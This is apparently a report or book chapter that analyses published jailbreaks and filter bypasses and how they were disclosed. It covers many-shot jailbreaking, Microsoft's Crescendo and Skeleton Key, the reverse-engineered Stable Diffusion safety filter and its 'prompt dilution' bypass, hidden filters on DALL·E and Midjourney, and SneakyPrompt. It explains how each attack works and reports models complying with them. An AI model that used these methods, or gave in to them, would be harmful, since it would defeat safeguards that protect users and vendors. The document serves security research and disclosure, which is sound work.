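The 2024 argument still holds for models no more capable than Claude 2.0. For a stronger model, the same reasoning would lead a company to deploy its mitigations, give its competitors a stated period to do the same, and then publish the general finding, perhaps without the details. Anthropic's use of the word "currently" leaves room for this change.

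### Later attacks and defences

Other researchers soon confirmed parts of the result. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model from Meta. *PANDAS* (2025), which describes a stronger version of the attack, found that adding examples did not always raise the success rate on open models of about that size. The two results are compatible because a harmful reply can become steadily more probable while the share of successful attempts levels off or fluctuates. Small models may also perform poorly on very long prompts.

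The attack can also be combined with others. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* introduced the random-alteration method that was later used to extract novels from Claude and GPT-4.1. Adding many-shot examples to that method achieved the same success rate 28 times faster against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before publishing, the researchers told other leading developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was closer to a standing channel than the single meeting Anthropic had held.

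Two papers cast doubt on the explanation that the model learns to comply from the examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered most. Repeating the same example or filling the prompt with random text could also get past a model's safeguards. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) likewise found that models refused less often as harmless text was added to the prompt.

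If length alone weakens refusals, a filter that looks for long runs of harmful dialogue will miss some attacks. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's attack failed when all the examples were about discrimination, even though those prompts were as long as the successful ones. The studies used different models, and both effects may be real. Safety training often consists largely of short conversations, which could make refusals less reliable in long ones, and harmful examples could then weaken them further.

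*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) introduces the most recent defence, SafeEnd, which resembles Anthropic's warnings. SafeEnd adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt. According to the paper, the harmful examples gradually move the model's internal representation of the question away from the region associated with refusal, and the safe example helps move it back. SafeEnd substantially reduced the attack's success rate on both downloadable and hosted models, with little loss of usefulness and a small increase in running time.

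SafeEnd succeeded with a single example placed after the attacker's examples, while Anthropic's 20 refusals, placed before them, barely helped. Anthropic's successful warning also had a part that came last. The position of the added text may therefore matter more than the amount, but this is only a guess, because the tests used different models and different text.

Neither addition removes the vulnerability, since the model can still learn harmful behaviour from its prompt, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave out the added text. An output classifier, such as those Anthropic later added, can evaluate an answer without processing the examples that produced it.

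It is not known how well many-shot jailbreaking works against the leading models of late 2026. Results for other attacks suggest that a fixed prompt from 2024 would do badly against some of these models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), requests disguised by fixed methods succeeded in 0.17% of about 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of a similar number on Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies were the most successful against both.

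The same study found that such gains can be lost. A single persuasive message, with no further attempts, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. A vendor that has blocked many-shot prompts on one model would therefore have to test for them again on the next.

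## Crescendo and Skeleton Key, reported by Microsoft

In 2024 Microsoft published two jailbreaks that work through conversation instead of one long or garbled prompt. Crescendo appeared on 2 April, the same day as Anthropic's report on many-shot jailbreaking, and Skeleton Key on 26 June. Both worked on models from several companies. Microsoft hosts other companies' models on its Azure cloud service and sells filters for them, so unlike the university teams of 2023, it had a commercial interest in the remedy.

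### Why a filter can miss an attack made of several messages

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attack over several messages in one conversation, and the model answers each in turn. Many-shot jailbreaking only imitates such a conversation within a single prompt, so a filter that checks that prompt checks the whole attack.

A filter that checks each new message in a conversation separately may find none of them harmful. For example, whether a request to rewrite the last answer in another form is harmful depends on what that answer contained. Microsoft reported in a blog post of 11 April 2024 that its standard prompt filter could not detect Crescendo for this reason, and that searching for keywords was not enough either. Alignment training has the same problem, because each message asks for only a little more than the model has already written.

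A product that kept no history would resist such attacks better, but a chatbot needs the history to hold a conversation.

### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a conversation that opens with a general question and moves by small steps towards the forbidden text. The attacker's messages refer back to the model's latest reply instead of naming what the attacker wants, so the model supplies nearly all the harmful material. The paper compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

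They tested the explanation on Llama 2 70B, an open model whose token probabilities they could read. They chose a mild task, leading the model in three messages to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They used the first word of its reply to estimate how often it would comply, since Llama 2 tends to begin refusals and agreements differently. With all three messages, the model complied with the last one 99.9% of the time. Without the first message, the rate fell to 17.3%. When the researchers kept all three messages but named the swear word in the last one instead of referring back to it, the rate fell below 1%.

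That last result is the best evidence for their account, because the history and the goal were the same and only the wording of the final request differed. The researchers also gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time, and the probability of compliance generally rose with each sentence. It stopped rising when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. But this is one short sequence on one model, and a swear word is much less harmful than a weapon recipe.

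The team also ran Crescendo by hand against ChatGPT, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama 2 70B, allowing up to four attempts at each of ten forbidden tasks. It succeeded in 59 of the 60 combinations of model and task, failing only to get a drug recipe from Gemini Ultra. The successes usually took fewer than five messages and always fewer than ten. In two of the Gemini Pro successes, the answer triggered an output filter in Google's consumer product, so the team used the API without the filter to confirm that the model had complied. According to the paper's introduction, Claude 2 fully resisted one task, but the results table lists a success.

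### The automated version

The team's tool, Crescendomation, runs the attack with GPT-4, which writes an opening question, reads the target model's reply and writes the next message, for up to ten turns. GPT-4 also judges whether each reply accomplishes the task. A second judge checks the first judge's reasoning, because GPT-4 sometimes stated that a reply did what the task asked but did not mark it as a success.

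When the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the conversation and tries another, up to ten times. The target therefore continues as though it had never refused. A filter that reads only the current conversation would also miss the refusals, but any log the vendor kept of all requests would include them.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers compared the tool with four earlier attacks, using 50 harmful requests from the collection Zou's team had compiled. The four were many-shot jailbreaking; PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a prompt; the Contextual Interaction Attack, which asks preparatory questions before the real one; and Chain of Attack, which automatically improves a series of prompts.

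| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least one success | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The averages show how often a single run worked. The other columns show the share of requests for which at least one run worked. Each attack had ten runs per request, except Chain of Attack, which the team ran with its default settings. In the abstract, Russinovich and colleagues report that Crescendo outperformed the other attacks on GPT-4 by 29–61%, which seems to be the difference in average success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate. Dividing by the other attacks' rates, as is usual, makes Crescendo's average 41% to 155%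 higher.

The comparison with Crescendo is probably unfair to many-shot jailbreaking. The Microsoft team didn't have Anthropic's data and code, so it rebuilt the method with other harmful examples, and it used 100 of them on GPT-4 instead of the 128 it wanted. GPT-4 was also the attacker and the judge in the tests, and the target in half of them, though the researchers read the highest-scoring answers themselves.

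The researchers also took conversations that had worked on one model and replayed them on another. Most tasks still succeeded, but less often, and a few almost never did. Crescendo therefore has no fixed string for vendors to block, unlike the suffixes published in 2023, and attackers can't be sure that copied text will work.

### The notice and Microsoft's filters

According to a later article, *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), the researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft about Crescendo three months before publication, which would be early January 2024, counting back from 2 April. They gave the companies the automated tool and worked examples. One vendor, which the article does not name, worked with them to improve its filters. Microsoft's blog post describes the other vendors as aware of the problem and focused on protecting their own platforms, but it is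 unknown what any of them changed.

Microsoft made two main changes to its own products. It gave its input filters the whole conversation instead of only the latest message, and found that this "significantly reduced" Crescendo's success even with the existing detectors. It also added an "AI Watchdog", a separate model, trained on examples of attacks, that screens both prompts and answers. SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method* gives much the same account. Microsoft also updated its Copilot assistants. It published no success rates from before and after these changes, though its post gives such figures for a defence against prompt injection.

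Fifteen months later, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. This seems to conflict with the post's claim for input filters. Perhaps the filter lowered the success rate, but not enough to count as a defence. They had also tested defences that add ethical reminders to each prompt, much like Anthropic's warnings. These made the attack harder on some tasks, but it still often succeeded, particularly with more turns.

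Output filters also had gaps. The Crescendo paper scored its results with Microsoft's Azure Content Filter, on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-4's instructions for a petrol bomb scored 5 for violence. Its article calling climate change a hoax scored 0, although the judge had rated the article a complete success. The filter had no category for misinformation.

### Skeleton Key

In a Skeleton Key attack, described in Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, the attacker asks the model to add to its rules instead of dropping them. The model is told to answer every request and put a warning on any answer it would otherwise have refused to give. If the model accepts, it replies that it has updated its guidelines. The attacker can then ask for anything directly, so a single success gives access to many subjects, whereas Crescendo has to work gradually towards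 each answer separately.

Microsoft does not explain why models comply. Perhaps adding a warning lets them follow the instruction while appearing responsible.

Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024 on requests about explosives, biological weapons, drugs, self-harm, racism and other subjects. Seven models complied fully:

- Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta)
- Gemini Pro (Google)
- GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o (OpenAI)
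- Mistral Large (Mistral)
- Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic)
- Command R Plus (Cohere)

Microsoft did not publish the number of requests or attempts, so nobody can compare these results with Crescendo's.

GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key, except when the new rule was in the system prompt, which Microsoft calls the system message. Ordinary users usually can't write there, but anyone building on the API can. Microsoft took this as a sign that GPT-4 distinguished the operator's instructions from the user's. But the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o, which also accept a separate system message, so having one is not enough to prevent it.

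Russinovich had already mentioned the technique, under the name "Master Key", in a talk at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. Microsoft told the affected vendors before publishing the full account, but it is unknown when it told them or whether they knew before the talk. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* gives the publication date as 26 June.

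Microsoft responded with Prompt Shields, an input filter that detects and blocks attempted jailbreaks of the models it hosts. The filter is on by default for models that Azure runs as a service, and customers can adjust its strictness. Microsoft recommended the strictest setting, along with an output filter, firm instructions in the system message and monitoring for repeated abuse. Microsoft also changed the software behind Copilot. An input filter should suit Skeleton Key better than Crescendo, because a Skeleton Key attacker has to state the new rule somewhere, and a filter can learn to recognise it.

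It is unknown what the six other companies replied or changed. The only outside check is a limited one in TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked by a whole new type of Skeleton*, for which a reporter tried the technique on ChatGPT and Gemini after the announcement. ChatGPT refused and Gemini complied. OpenAI may have fixed something, or ChatGPT may have refused by chance, but Gemini evidently still had the vulnerability.

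| | Crescendo | Skeleton Key |
|---|---|---|
| Found | By Microsoft researchers, date unknown | By Microsoft, date unknown; tests in April and May 2024 |
| Reported | To OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic | To the affected vendors, date unknown |
| Window | About three months | Unknown |
| Response | Microsoft: whole-conversation filter, AI Watchdog, Copilot changes. One unnamed vendor: better filters. Others: unknown | Microsoft: Prompt Shields, Copilot changes. Others: unknown |
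| Published | 2 April 2024, with the method | 26 June 2024, with an example of the attack text |
| What followed | Free testing tool; stronger multi-turn attacks by others | Added to the same free tool; still worked on Gemini in one reporter's test |

### The finder that sells the filter

DailyAI wrote that the Skeleton Key research was "in part, an opportunity to market" Azure safety features such as Prompt Shields. The site gave no further argument, but Microsoft's filter became more useful the worse the models looked, and Microsoft chose both the tests and the publication date, by which time its own protection was ready. After describing the flaw, Microsoft's post recommends settings for one of its products and then covers other Microsoft security products that work with it.

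Still, the flaw was real, and others could check it because Microsoft added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its free tool for testing AI systems. Anyone could use PyRIT against any model, including one behind Prompt Shields. The report also reflected badly on Microsoft's own catalogue, since two of the seven models named in it were OpenAI's, which Microsoft sells through Azure. A host that knows its customers are renting vulnerable models has good reason to tell them. It can immediately put a filter in front of another company's model, while retraining the model is up to that company.

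This is a much better reason to publish the flaw than to recommend the product. Microsoft did not publish attack success rates with Prompt Shields on or off, compare it with any other filter, or state how many legitimate requests the strictest setting would block. Customers therefore had to rely on the seller's word for how well the filter worked. A finder with a product to sell could address most of this problem by publishing those figures or having someone else measure them.

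Publishing the attack text was a separate problem because at least one rival's chatbot was still vulnerable, though the text did help customers recognise the attack. Microsoft had already protected its own services, so it could have waited for the other vendors to confirm their fixes with little downside.

### Multi-turn attacks on the models of 2025 and 2026

Crescendo remained effective in 2025 against circuit breakers, a defence that had stopped most other attacks. This form of training disrupts a model's internal signals when it starts to produce harmful text. It had held single-turn attacks not seen in training to an average success rate of 3.8%, but *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded. The exact rate is doubtful because the automated judge did not always apply the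 researchers' definition of success, but the gap is too wide for judging errors to explain fully.

Later attacks improved on Crescendo. *X-Teaming*, which uses several cooperating attacker models, reached success rates of up to 98.1% on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. The paper gives 46% for Crescendo and 12.5% for the 2023 suffix search.

For the next generation of models, the results depend heavily on who did the testing. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), Chain of Attack never succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the paper's own multi-turn method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-5 and 65% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of its successes on GPT-5 were indirect, meaning the model leaked harmful information without fully answering the request. *ICON* (2026) claims success rates of 97.0% on Claude 4.5, 96.5% on GPT-5.1 and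 92.5% on Gemini 3 Pro for the multi-turn attack it introduces. All of these success rates come from the teams that built the attacks, which have a reason to make them look strong.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not rank published success rates for multi-turn attacks because studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Some studies count one harmful reply as a success, while others require the model to complete a harmful task.

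Success in a multi-turn test also does not show that the extra turns mattered. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each. Three of those four jailbreaks came in the first round, and only the GPT-5.2 attack had to adapt after a refusal. The attacking model also refused to write some of its messages to Gemini, which may have made Gemini look more resistant than it was. Five conversations per model are too few to give reliable success rates.

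Stricter judging gives much lower success rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counted a jailbreak only if four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, agreed. The strongest method, which repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fable 5's rate was lower than Opus 4.8's mostly because it answered less often, replying to 56.1% of attempts compared with 91.0%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the success rates were nearly equal at 9.7% and 10.1%. It is unknown whether the study also tried Crescendo.

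*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searches for universal jailbreaks of any kind, counting a method if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A method that got a harmful answer half the time would not count, so an attacker who keeps trying for one answer could still succeed against a model with no universal jailbreak on this test.

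## The reverse-engineered safety filter of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, on 22 August 2022. The software's safety filter replaced some pictures with a black square. The filter's code was public, but its developers had hidden the list of things it blocked. That October, Rando, Paleka and colleagues recovered nearly the whole list and found that it covered only nudity and sex (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). They also found an easy way to get explicit pictures past the filter.

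Reverse engineering a filter means working out an undocumented rule from the filter's code or behaviour. An attacker can bypass a filter by trial and error without knowing its rule, and knowing the rule does not guarantee a bypass. Rando and colleagues, who had access to the code, both worked out the rule and bypassed the filter. People studying a hosted service can observe only its behaviour, but Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, in *Exposing the Guardrails*, worked out the structure of the filters on OpenAI's DALL·E image generator from its response times.

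### From a picture to a score

Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, with the user's request guiding each step. The filter checked only the finished picture, not the request.

To do this it used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and texts into vectors, or lists of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and a text describing it get vectors that point in similar directions. For each new picture, the filter ran through three steps:

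1. CLIP turned the picture into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. The filter compared this vector with 17 stored vectors, each made from a word or short phrase for a forbidden concept.
3. If the similarity to any of them was above that concept's threshold, the user got a black square.

The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter's 17 thresholds ranged from 0.18 to 0.22, and nine of them were 0.19.

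Three more stored vectors represented "special care" concepts. If a picture matched one of them, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses this rule, but the code quoted in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) matches the main text.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for swimmers at a beach and generates two harmless pictures from different noise. The first scores 0.185 against a concept with a threshold of 0.19, so the user sees it. In the second, a swimmer stands closer to the viewer and the score is 0.195, so the user gets a black square. If the first picture had also matched a special care concept, the threshold would have dropped to 0.18 and the filter would have blocked it too.

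### Recovering the list

The stored vectors worked somewhat like hashes, the scrambled versions of passwords that websites keep instead of the passwords. A thief who can't unscramble a hash can still scramble every word in a dictionary and look for a match. Rando and colleagues guessed that the hidden concepts were short English phrases, so they could use the same attack.

The researchers first had to find out which version of CLIP the filter used, which they found only in proposed code changes that the developers had not merged. They then ran a list of words through that version, combining 10,000 common English words with collections of offensive words, names of body parts and names of popular Reddit forums. A similarity of 1 to a stored vector meant an exact match. Some concepts were two-word phrases, but their individual words scored high enough for the researchers to guess the combination.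 The search took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

The method exactly matched 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts and two of the three special care concepts. Its best guesses for the other three had similarities between 0.93 and 0.95. After the paper came out, the researchers learned that the plain-text list was already public in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Nothing there identified it as the filter's list. The list confirmed their method and corrected the three guesses. One guess, "naked person", had a similarity of 0.93 but missed that the real entry specified a child.

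### What the filter blocked and what it let through

All 17 forbidden concepts were about nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children. The filter ignored violence and gore. This included violence against children, because a special care match only tightened the thresholds for sexual content. The filter also didn't block realistic pictures of real people in invented situations, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time.

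The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 results. It rejected none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP evidently placed pictures of Trump close to the vector for "nsfw" (not safe for work). These few attempts don't establish an error rate, but others had similar trouble. Boykis got a black square for a picture of dolphins. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) did not use the filter to measure inappropriate images because it flagged too many acceptable ones.

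### Why extra detail lowered the score

The filter also missed some of the sexual content it was supposed to catch, because it gave one score to the whole picture. When only some of the things in a picture are explicit, the picture's vector describes all of them and lies further from the vector for nudity alone. The researchers call this "prompt dilution". One request of this kind got explicit pictures past the filter about half the time, and the method required no knowledge of the hidden list.

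A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect is, though CLIP does not add up the parts of a scene this neatly. Suppose a picture scores 0.25 against a forbidden concept, and added scenery contributes a second vector of equal length, at right angles to both the picture's vector and the concept's. The combined vector is √2 times as long but extends no further in the concept's direction, so the score falls to 0.25/√2, or about 0.18. That is below the threshold of 0.19, although the explicit part of the picture is unchanged.

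The filter checked only the generated image, so the extra words in a diluted prompt helped evade it only by changing that image. A later survey, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), instead attributes the effect to a change in the prompt's vector. Rando and colleagues suggested scoring each part of an image separately, retraining CLIP to give more weight to explicit content, or adding a filter that checks the prompt.

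### The report to Stability AI

Stability AI's website had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so the researchers wrote to a general "info" address. They also notified the developers who had added Stable Diffusion to the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

- Found: by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Centre for the Governance of AI, in Stable Diffusion v1.4, around September 2022.
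- Reported: to the Stable Diffusion team and the Hugging Face developers, on an unknown date.
- Window: unknown. The paper summarises the replies, so both groups knew by its November 2022 version, but it is uncertain whether they knew before the first version in October.
- Response: they acknowledged that the filter was "far from perfect". It is unknown whether anyone changed it because of the report.
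- Published: October 2022, with the recovered list and examples of requests that got through.
- What followed: Stability AI began filtering its training data, without publicly linking this to the report.

The filter's developers added it to the code three days before the public release, after researchers already had access to the model. In early 2025, the filter's documentation, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, still had "More information needed" in place of a description.

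### Was it a vulnerability?

Dilution was pointless for anyone running Stable Diffusion on their own computer, since switching the filter off took less effort than getting round it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as a default setting that would remove pictures the user might not want, with parameters that could be "readily adjusted". According to Boykis, people who downloaded the model directly, without Hugging Face's library, got no filter at all.

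Visitors to a website built on the model, by contrast, can't edit the code on its server. If the operator relies on the filter and a visitor gets an explicit picture past it, the visitor has exploited a vulnerability in the website. So dilution was a flaw only for products that used the filter to restrict someone other than the person running it.

The categories missing from the filter are harder to classify. The filter had no rule against violent images, so users could generate them without bypassing anything. But the model's documentation listed "egregious violence and gore" as misuse, and a developer could reasonably have assumed that the filter checked for it. The fault was in the documentation, and a few sentences would have fixed it.

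### Should filters be secret?

Rando and colleagues argued for publishing how filters work, on the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design. A developer who knows that a filter ignores gore can add one that catches it, and outsiders can find errors and suggest fixes. Publication also makes it harder to use a filter for covert censorship, since nobody can tell from a list of vectors alone whether the filter blocks pornography or images of a politician. The researchers wanted vendors to publish known failures as well, as the software industry keeps public lists of vulnerabilities.

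The developers gave two reasons for secrecy. In the model's documentation, natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme* described the concepts as "intentionally hidden" to make reverse engineering less likely. In their reply to the researchers, the developers said they wanted to spare users from reading explicit words. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid point but thought the drawbacks outweighed it.

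Neither reason is strong in this case. Hiding the words delayed reverse engineering by about a minute of computing, and the bypass did not require them. The developers could have avoided explicit language by naming the categories instead of the words. A user had asked for this in the discussion under natolambert's change, suggesting "at least broad hints" of what the filter detected besides nudity, though it detected nothing else.

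Secrecy is easier to justify for a hosted service, where outsiders can't copy the stored vectors and test millions of guesses in private. Even there, a vendor could publish the categories it blocks and keep the thresholds secret.

### Filtering the training data

The researchers also recommended removing unwanted images from the training set, which they expected to work much better than any output filter. Stability AI did this for version 2.0, released in November 2022, training the model from scratch on images that a LAION classifier had screened for pornography. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the cut-off, an estimated 0.1 probability of being unsafe, as conservative.

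Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users accused the company of censorship.

The new filter, which screened the training data, made the same kind of mistake as the old one. It removed so many harmless pictures of people that version 2.0 drew people badly, as Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Within weeks, the company released version 2.1, which was trained further on data screened with a less aggressive filter.

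Filtering the training data did not fully remove the model's ability to produce explicit images either. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, a user reported that such images were still easy to produce and that the library no longer included the output filter by default, so they had to use the one from version 1.5. Mostaque also pointed out that anyone could fine-tune the model to generate adult content again.

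### Removing a concept from the weights

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to remove a concept from an existing one. Safe Latent Diffusion, introduced in Schramowski's paper, steers each picture away from inappropriate content during generation without changing the model's weights. Concept erasure goes further and changes the weights so that the model no longer draws the concept when asked, and users can't switch it off as they can the filter.

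Researchers already doubted in 2023 whether the removal lasts, and *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) introduced a tool for testing it. *VisualErase* (2026) describes how attackers first searched for alternative prompts, then computed artificial tokens that stood in for the erased concept, and most recently recovered concepts without any text. Several defences train the model against the first two kinds of attack, but they are still built around text.

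*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that three newer methods, including its own, resisted hostile prompts much better than the early methods ESD and UCE. The most resistant was ConceptPrune, which sets the neurons associated with a concept to zero. These tests measured only whether text prompts could bring the concept back.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) tests concept erasure without relying on words. The tester gives the model a half-finished picture that still contains traces of the erased concept and checks whether the model completes it. If it does, the weights still hold the concept, and the erasure has mainly cut its link to the prompt. The paper calls the resulting impression of safety an "illusion of robustness" and illustrates it with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which researchers had erased golf balls.

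This matters for Stability AI, whose transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 describes further training to remove harmful concepts before a model's release. The company stress-tested whether any of its models could produce child abuse material, using adult-content prompts as a stand-in, and reported no problems. Prompt tests are a sensible check on what ordinary users can generate, but they would not detect a concept that remained in the weights and could be reached another way. The company also filters prompts and images on its hosted service, and its *Stable Safety* page now gives a dedicated address for reporting misuse.

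There may be a limit to what any erasure method can achieve. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) defines an overlap coefficient, κ, as the share of a concept's region in the model's internal activations that other concepts also use. If κ is 0, a developer can in principle erase the concept without harming anything else. As κ rises, the developer has to accept either less durable erasure or a model that is worse at drawing related things, and the paper derives a lower bound on that loss. The overlap comes mostly from closely related concepts. Unlike a golf ball, which shares little with other subjects, nudity shares a great deal with ordinary pictures of people, which also got worse when Stability AI filtered the training data for version 2.0.

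## Hidden filters of hosted image generators

Hosted image generators such as DALL·E, Midjourney and Microsoft Designer run their filters on the vendor's servers, so outsiders can't read the code as they could with Stable Diffusion. They see only the picture or refusal that a prompt returns. Users and researchers have still learned a good deal about these filters since 2022, and have bypassed several of them. The vendors' responses are harder to establish.

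### What a refusal gives away

A vendor can place a safeguard at three points. A prompt filter reads the request and can refuse it before the model generates an image. Some look for listed words, while others judge how close the request's meaning is to forbidden subjects. An image filter checks the finished picture and can withhold it. Prompt rewriting lets the request through but changes its wording before it reaches the image model, without telling the user.

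Outsiders can often tell prompt filters from image filters by varying a request slightly. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* describes how Microsoft's Bing Image Creator refused every prompt containing the full name "Julius Caesar", even one about petting a cat, but drew a Roman leader for "Caesar" alone. This suggests a prompt filter that matches full names, since an image filter would presumably have treated the pictures from both prompts alike.

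Repeating a request also helps, because an image filter may block one generated image and pass the next, whereas a simple prompt filter treats the same prompt the same way every time.

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) audited five image generators and found that most blocks happened at the prompt. Less often, a service generated pictures and then withheld them, sometimes displaying a black screen. DALL·E 3 in Bing Image Creator blocked the most and Midjourney the least. But Midjourney was also the hardest to audit, because it could ban users who kept sending prompts it considered inappropriate, which deters researchers as well as abusers.

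### The words DALL·E 2 added

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for making DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In its own tests, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

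The same day, a Twitter user named Andy Baio posted an experiment that suggested an answer. He had asked DALL·E 2 for a sign without specifying the text, and some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "black" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported the same finding.

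The experiment worked because the image model received the user's words and the words OpenAI added as a single prompt and drew both. Language models similarly confuse a user's text with the developer's in a prompt injection, though here nobody gained control of anything. Nobody could tell from the pictures how often OpenAI added words or by what rule.

Knowing which words were added to prompts did not help anyone make a forbidden picture, so there was little reason to warn OpenAI before disclosing them. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objected that prompts were changed secretly and without consent, and that the changes could spoil prompts carefully worded to get an exact result.

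Prompt rewriting later became one of DALL·E 3's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the system was meant to refuse requests for pictures of public figures or modify them to remove the figure. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* reports that the system sometimes refuses openly and sometimes replaces a leader's name with a generic phrase without telling the user. These safeguards make political fakes harder to produce, but when a prompt is silently rewritten, honest users can't tell why their picture came out wrong.

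### Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney at first relied on a list of banned words, which covered sexual and violent language and the names of some political and religious figures. According to TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a list of banned words in Midjourney?*, the company kept revising the list and did not publish it, so users compiled their own. Anyone could find a banned word by deleting words from a refused prompt until Midjourney accepted it, but they risked losing their account.

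*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) tested how much protection one banned word gave. Midjourney was blocking any prompt containing the letters "Afghan" because of a copyright problem with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, a rule that would also have blocked a request for a map of Afghanistan. The researchers used a program to find a string of tokens close in meaning to a target phrase but without the banned ones. Midjourney reproduced the photograph from the resulting prompt.

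Banning the words in the new prompt would not have helped for long, because the program could have searched again with a longer list of words to avoid. According to the paper, probably only filters that examine the content, rather than particular words, could solve the problem. It is unknown whether anyone told Midjourney before publication.

In May 2023 Midjourney began replacing the list with an AI system that reads the whole prompt, so a word could be allowed in one context and refused in another. This should reduce mistaken refusals, but no prompt filter can catch a harmless request that produces an explicit picture. Thalen, in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*, reported that Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, had got pictures of naked women from version 6 by repeatedly asking for ordinary images such as photographs of a beach party.

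Midjourney banned Boucher. The Daily Dot, which published Thalen's article, then opened its own account and got similar pictures. Boucher wrote that he would have accepted the ban if the company had then fixed the fault.

### SneakyPrompt

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for prompts that get past a hidden filter. The team, from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, posted the first version in May 2023 and revised it that November. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

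The program takes a request that the filter blocks and tries replacements for the offending words. A replacement succeeds if the filter lets it through and the picture still shows what the original request described. The program receives a small penalty for each refusal, which grows with the number of queries, and a reward for each picture based on its similarity to the original request, as measured by CLIP. A small neural network learns from these penalties and rewards which replacements to try next, a method called reinforcement learning.

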